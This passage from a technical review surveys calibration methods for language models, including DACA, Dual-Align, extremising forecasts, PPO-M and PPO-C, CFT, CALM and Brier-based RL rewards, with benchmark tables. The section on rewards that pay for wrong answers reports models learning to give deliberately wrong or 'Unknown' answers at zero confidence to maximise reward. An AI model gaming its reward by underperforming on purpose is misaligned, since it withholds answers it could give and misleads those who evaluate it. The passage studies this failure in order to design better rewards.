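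Separate corrections are the obvious remedy if there are enough labels to fit them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, sorted code samples into clusters by their embeddings and fitted a Platt map for each cluster. In tests of 14 models, this improved on a single map mainly when models revised code in response to reviewers' comments, and less when they repaired bugs or security flaws. As the raw score, the lowest token probability in the revision worked better than averages over all its tokens, presumably because one wrong token can break a program.

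Using a separate map for each task keeps the ranking within each task but can change the ranking across tasks. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 pairs of scores in which one beat the other in every task. When the tasks were pooled, the worse score had the higher AUROC in 66 of the pairs. Rescaling the scores separately in each task removed all 66 reversals without changing any ranking within a task.

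*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. An added component uses features of each token prediction to compute the number that divides its logits, which could be 1.2 for one token and 3 for another. The component is trained on an ordinary SFT data set without changing the language model. On three language benchmarks, the method improved calibration by 10% to 50% compared with earlier corrections.

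A varying temperature can reorder confidences from different questions, so unlike a single Platt map, it could also improve AUROC. It also has plenty of labels to train on, because every token in the SFT data serves as a label. But these labels show which token the example's writer chose, not whether an answer is true.

### The base model as a guide

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to write the answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with a base model's probabilities. If the base model is calibrated, the tuned model should be about as confident as the base model when both give the same answer. The method chooses the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the tuned model's rescaled ones.

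Fitting a single temperature to match the base model's probabilities fails if every question is used. Suppose there are two options and the base model gives A 0.70. If the tuned model's logit for A is 4 higher than its logit for B, a temperature of 4.7 makes the two models' probabilities equal. If its logit for B is 4 higher, no temperature can lower B below 0.50, so the best match is an infinite temperature. A moderate share of such questions pulls the shared temperature far too high. The base model's 0.30 for B is also a poor target, since the tuned model may have switched to B because it has become more accurate. DACA, the method Luo and colleagues propose, therefore uses only questions on which both models have the same top answer.

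They tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each. The table gives the average ECE. The third column uses CAPE, a method that changes the order of the options to reduce position bias.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA, no labels | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
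| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as using labels, and slightly better for three of the four models. This is plausible because the validation sets for single subjects are small, and a label gives only the right answer to a question, whereas the base model gives a full set of probabilities. The remaining errors of 0.08 or 0.09 may be mostly noise from the small number of questions per subject.

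The guide can be a model other than the tuned model's own base version, which helps with closed models. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.212. Guidance from each of three small base models lowered it to between 0.070 and 0.080, with better calibrated guides giving lower values. DACA also lowered the ECE after each stage of tuning a Llama 3.1 8B model, from 0.149 to 0.046 after SFT and from 0.251 to 0.054 after DPO.

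Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among answers above fixed confidence thresholds. This is largely because lowering the confidences leaves fewer answers above each threshold, and those answers are more likely to be correct. The higher accuracy is not evidence of better discrimination.

Selecting questions by agreement introduces a bias. For example, a base model might answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.60 and get 60 right, so it is calibrated on the full set. Suppose the tuned model gives the same answer on 70 of them, and 49 of those shared answers are right. The base model is underconfident on these 70 questions, because its accuracy there is 70%. DACA would therefore adjust the tuned model's confidence toward 0.60 on answers that are right 70% of the time.

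In January 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced a later method, Dual-Align, which includes the disagreements again. For each question, it finds the layer at which the two models' predictions diverge most sharply and tracks the logit of the predicted answer from there to the last layer. It applies a softmax to these logits, one per layer, and computes the entropy of the result, which is low when the model's support for its answer is concentrated in a few layers and high when it is spread over many. Tuned models with extreme confidence tended to have abnormally low entropy. Dual-Align looks for a temperature that brings the tuned model's entropy close to the base model's while also matching the final probabilities, as before. It gives the entropy more weight on questions where the two models diverge more sharply.

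| Tuned model, MMLU | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align calibrated these three models nearly as well as methods that use labelled data. Its advantage was smaller for other sizes of Qwen2.5. It lowered the 7B model's ECE from 0.207 to 0.094, compared with 0.103 for DACA, and the 32B model's only from 0.113 to 0.092.

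The explanation for why Dual-Align works is less well supported than its results. Matching the final probabilities on all questions barely helped the Llama model, leaving an ECE of 0.103, while matching only the entropy gave 0.061, so entropy matching clearly contributes. But starting at a fixed point three quarters of the way through the network worked about as well as finding the layer of divergence for each question. Dual-Align also still produces a single temperature. It chooses that temperature better, but it cannot treat agreements and disagreements differently once the model is in use.

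### Forecasts that are too cautious

The corrections so far mostly shrink log-odds. Forecasting systems often increase their magnitude instead, which statisticians call extremising. The idea comes from combining human forecasts. If half of a group has seen decisive evidence and forecasts 0.99, while the other half has not and forecasts 0.50, the average is 0.745, although the evidence justifies 0.99. Multiplying the average's log-odds by a factor above 1 moves it towards the better-informed forecast.

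Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, apply this to a system in which ten agents search the news and write forecasts, and a supervisor resolves their disagreements. The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. This turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. Alur and colleagues argue that language models give probabilities too close to 0.5, probably because of RLHF. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model estimated that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years had a 0.13% chance of being broken in any week, yet gave it only a 97% chance of lasting the month.

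One study compared corrections on the average of ten forecasts, using questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events. The table gives Brier scores. Without correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Map | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | none | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

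The linear map did better than the more flexible isotonic map in both comparisons. Maps fitted on the older questions lost much of their benefit. The best factor for the full system would have been 2.27. For human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, it was 1.72, so human forecasters can be too cautious as well.

A year later the same factor made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The correction also made contradictions larger. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, and the average squared deviation from one grew from 0.047 to 0.076.

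Averaging probably explains part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues describe their inputs as ensemble means, but the starting score of 0.1517 comes from single runs, which have no averaging to correct for. Averaging ten runs, with no other correction, improved the score to 0.1417. The prompt also told GPT-5.1 that scoring would penalise overconfidence, and the model and questions were different. The rise doesn't prove that the original forecasts were well calibrated, because a factor of √3 (about 1.73) can overcorrect. If the right factor were 1.2, a forecast of 0.70 should become 0.73, but √3 would raise it to 0.81.

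Fitting both numbers produced much larger gains in a related task. Igoe and colleagues fitted a Platt map for each model in each of three areas of biology, using half of the hypotheses to correct the probabilities of the other half. The Brier scores of the four models without special training fell by 0.077 to 0.102. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.288 to 0.206, so both now clearly beat the score of 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves had slightly different maps. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but worsened their ranking.

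The intercept probably accounts for much of this improvement. The models' probabilities were systematically too low on a test where half of the hypotheses were true. If a model assigns 0.25 to hypotheses that are true half of the time, adding an intercept of 1.10 to the log-odds corrects the error, whereas multiplying the log-odds by √3 moves the forecast the wrong way, to 0.13. The test also used existing experimental results with a known base rate, not future events, and a fitted intercept is only valid while the base rate holds.

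The benefit of Platt scaling depends on the model, even on similar questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested it in his forecasting system on ForecastBench. It raised Kimi K2.5's score by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale when the model was given the crowd's forecast, and by 1.5 points when it was not. He found no statistically clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

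A slope fitted to one forecasting system may not suit another. Changing the model, the prompt, the type of question or the number of runs averaged can change the slope, and may move it from one side of 1 to the other. The safe procedure is to fit the slope and intercept on resolved questions, with the system set up as it will be used, then check the Brier score on questions left out of the fit and keep the original probabilities if the score does not improve.

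## Training models to be calibrated

Corrections after training can only rescale the probabilities a model already gives. Changing the training could do more, for example by teaching a model to lower its confidence on answers it is likely to get wrong. Some training methods target token probabilities and others target stated confidence, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

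Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced language models' overstated confidence to the reward model. They used about 3,000 prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better ("chosen") response with a worse ("rejected") one. They made two copies of each response and added a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of the chosen responses and 87% of the rejected ones. When the chosen responses stated low confidence and the rejected ones stated high confidence, ArmoRM picked the better response only 41% of the time, down from 92% when neither stated any confidence.

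The 97% is appropriate because a good response should get high confidence, but the 87% for rejected responses is a problem. The ideal figure for rejected responses is still above zero, because some may be less helpful rather than false.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M trains the reward model further on responses with random confidences attached, using the loss

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

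where R is the reward and σ the logistic function. In the Llama reward model they corrected, this cut the preference for high confidence on rejected responses from 94% to 38%. It also cut the preference on chosen responses from 97% to 64%, so part of the change is a general shift towards low numbers.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, then adjusts the score:

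reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score, "average" is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains a point if s = 1 and loses a point if s = 0.

The table shows chain-of-thought results averaged over six question sets. The third row is a control in which the model is asked for its confidence during training, but the reward model is left uncorrected.

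| Training | Llama 3 8B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Mistral 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.348 | 0.570 | 58.3% | 0.342 | 0.570 | 61.8% |
| PPO | 0.298 | 0.579 | 64.4% | 0.337 | 0.557 | 63.4% |
| PPO, confidence requested | 0.348 | 0.538 | 63.9% | 0.333 | 0.554 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.256 | 0.573 | 66.1% | 0.272 | 0.602 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.208 | 0.575 | 65.8% | 0.296 | 0.596 | 64.3% |

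The control supports the diagnosis for Llama but not for Mistral. Llama's ECE rose by 0.05 when the biased reward model scored stated confidences. Both corrections lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. But Llama's AUROC did not improve, so correction mostly lowered the model's stated confidences without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A weakness of PPO-C is that its reward is linear in the stated confidence s. The model therefore maximizes the reward by stating full confidence whenever the expected score is above average and zero confidence whenever it is below. This leaves no incentive to state 70%, and PPO-C's good results may depend on stopping training before the model reaches that optimum.

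Adding the PPO-M loss to DPO worked better, lowering Mistral's average ECE from 0.329 to 0.184 and raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data produced about half of each gain. None of the corrections reduced helpfulness much. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

### Fine-tuning after preference tuning

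*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* targets token probabilities and attributes their overconfidence to preference collapse. Collapse means that the tuned model favours the preferred response more strongly than raters do:

p(w) / (p(w) + p(l)) > share of raters who prefer w to l

The earlier DPO example, in which a 60% preference multiplied the odds by 58, shows how this can happen. The paper proposes that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. That is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not separate this cause from others, such as rewards for correctness.

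The paper also covers when calibrating a model requires lowering its accuracy. The threshold is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. If this is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy is "calibratable", meaning further training could bring its ECE to zero without making it less accurate. A model with 70% accuracy is "non-calibratable", because by definition no model that accurate has an ECE of zero.

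The threshold can only describe what a particular network and training method can achieve, since any model could bring its top-answer ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real network.

For calibratable models, the paper recommends calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is SFT on multiple-choice questions with log loss on the correct letter. Xie and colleagues' SFT after reinforcement learning worked similarly. The next table shows the top-answer ECE of four tuned models after training on 3,000 questions from three question sets. The last three columns are for ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training.

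| Model | Before | Temperature | CFT | ARC, before | ARC, temperature | ARC, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT also raised accuracy slightly in every case, and GPT-4 preferred the CFT model's responses to the original model's between 46% and 62% of the time, so helpfulness did not fall much. But CFT's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the measure. When the paper scored all the options on the familiar question sets, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models.

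A second method, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. To limit overconfidence, it repeatedly sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and pulls the confidence in each bin towards the share answered correctly. Accuracy on the familiar sets rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, while the ECE stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The paper interprets this as a move into the non-calibratable regime. But RCFT was about as accurate as CFT on ARC-Challenge, so much of the extra accuracy may come from overfitting to the familiar sets, which would also explain the higher ECE.

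### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

A temperature fitted on one task can fail on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a paper from August 2026, try to build a correction that generalises into the weights. Their method, CALM, also targets token probabilities. It is a bilevel method, which means that one optimisation runs inside another:

- The inner level fine-tunes the weights on example answers with the log loss, after multiplying each token's logit by a scale and adding an offset.
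- The outer level adjusts those scales and offsets to make the predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy. It needs no labels.

Maximizing entropy alone would push the model all the way to a uniform guess. The inner level is meant to prevent this by requiring the weights to still predict the example answers well. An exact solution would require second derivatives across billions of weights, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives.

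In the main test, the methods trained on Alpaca's general instructions and then faced multiple-choice exams.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature | CFT | CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
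| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models, and temperature scaling made two of them worse than no correction. However, CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy by eight points, and Jin and colleagues found that the Llama and Mistral results varied considerably between training runs. After training on a different trivia set, CALM lowered the average error of semantic confidence on free-text trivia from 0.085 to 0.067.

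When the training and test questions came from the same source, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.06, and CALM had 0.04 to 0.25. Temperature scaling is therefore a sensible first choice when labelled questions from the task are available. CFT did badly even in this setting, with an ECE near 0.24 for every model, although the earlier paper reports 0.02 to 0.07 for the same four models. The two papers differ in the amount of data and the training settings, so CFT may be quite sensitive to these choices.

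### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right and the model outputs a confidence q. The expected reward is p, whatever q is, so this reward does not train the model to express doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty for stated confidence. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

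y − (q − y)²

Its expected value is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared term is smallest at q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability as its confidence. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with their method, RLCR, and with a separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. The last three columns show averages over six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

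| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as expected if it always stated complete confidence. It never practised stating a confidence during training, so the classifier is a fairer comparison. RLCR was only slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA, but it ranked answers much better on the other datasets. Unlike most corrections applied after training, RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration.

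Its calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where its ECE was still high at 0.21. Accuracy suffered little, except in one variant for mathematics that began with a short round of SFT on written analyses of uncertainty. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the SFT made the model forget some of what it knew. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning and trains it with a Brier-type reward.

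### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The weight k on the Brier penalty cannot be too large. When a model's confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − k × p(1 − p). The table gives this value for several rewards. If it is negative, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which always earns 0.

| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
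|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, plus Brier (k = 1) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Right or wrong, plus double Brier (k = 2) | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Right or wrong, plus log loss | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

If the Brier penalty in the reward is doubled, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right earns more reward by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, this is the best policy for any question the model can't answer with certainty.

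*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether a reward ever favors wrong answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If stating accurate confidence is optimal, the best expected reward changes with the chance p of being right at the rate f(p) − g(p). This rate must never be negative, or the model could gain by being right less often. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, checking the lowest confidence is enough. Near c = 0, the k = 1 reward passes because it gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, while double Brier fails because it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

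In July 2026, Tan and colleagues published tests of these rewards on small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B at each difficulty level of a modified HotpotQA and on the easy questions of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
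| Plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier reward, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They did this even when they had a fair chance of being right, and not just on hopeless questions, where an operator might welcome that reply. Double Brier did no visible harm on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, so testing on a single data set can miss a flaw in a reward.

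Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, while keeping accurate confidence optimal. In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum, and the models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalised less. One reward, a hybrid of Brier and log loss, met the theoretical conditions but still cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%.

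### The probability of the answer token

The same reasoning applies to the probabilities of answer options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a right-or-wrong reward to make these probabilities overconfident, and trains directly on a scoring rule instead. This is possible whenever the right option is known. Reinforcement learning is useful when a system sees only the result of the option it chose. For example, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was right, but if it was wrong, doesn't show which one would have been right.

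Calibration is harder to train when a model reasons before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and elsewhere sampled 64 chains of thought per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to 99.9% of the chains, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning strengthens the better outputs a model already produces, and these models produced almost no moderately confident answers to strengthen.

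They then replaced the reasoning for one question with another question's reasoning, which led to a different answer. The models switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This supports the earlier point that the answer token mostly repeats a conclusion already in the reasoning.

Their remedy applies GRPO to the reasoning tokens and a separate cross-entropy loss to the answer token. The target for that token is a probability of 1 if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The table averages the results for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training used 500 questions from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's moderation set, and the other two datasets test each skill on new data.

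| Test | GRPO: accuracy | ECE | Modified GRPO: accuracy | ECE | SFT: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.8% | 0.187 | 78.4% | 0.131 | 76.3% | 0.074 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.1% | 0.077 | 92.5% | 0.030 | 86.9% | 0.046 |
| OpenAI moderation | 88.5% | 0.113 | 88.9% | 0.076 | 86.5% | 0.042 |
| XSTest moderation (new) | 84.6% | 0.153 | 85.4% | 0.103 | 83.0% | 0.090 |

The modified method kept most of GRPO's accuracy and lowered the ECE on all four tests, including the new ones. SFT was better calibrated on three of the tests but less accurate, partly because Yaldiz and colleagues trained it to answer without reasoning.

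Some of the remaining error comes from the choice of targets. If an answer has a probability p of being right and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is p + (1 − p)/K, which is higher than p. With two options, an answer that is right 60% of the time has an average target of 0.8. On the moderation set the models were wrong about 11% of the time, so this effect alone would produce an ECE of 0.05 to 0.06, compared with the measured 0.07 to 0.09. A proper scoring rule on the same token would not have this bias.

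### Scoring single claims

A single reward for a whole response is a weak signal for calibration when the response contains many claims, each with its own stated confidence. Suppose each claim adds y + 1 − (q − y)² to the reward, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A response with eight true claims out of ten, all stated at 0.9, scores 16.3. A response with six true claims scores 12.7 at the same confidence and 13.6 at an accurate 0.6. Two more true claims raise the reward by 3.6, while correcting the confidence raises it by only 0.9, so the model mainly learns which claims to make.

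Liu and Wang observed this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with such a combined reward, which also subtracted a small fixed penalty per claim. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. As true claims became more common during training, high confidence became a safe choice for every claim. Giving false claims more weight and comparing 16 responses per prompt instead of four helped only slightly. Using GRPO for calibration alone did not improve the ranking.

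Their solution was to train confidence separately, using DPO on pairs of responses that contain the same claims but state different confidences. A final stage of reinforcement learning then rewarded true claims while excluding the confidence tokens from the update. On FactBench, this gave an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.621 for the best combined reward. The ECE was slightly better (0.136 against 0.143) and the Brier score slightly worse (0.195 against 0.188). Separate training therefore mainly helps find the false claims in a text. The objection is also weaker for the short answers that Damani and colleagues studied, where each response has one answer and one confidence.
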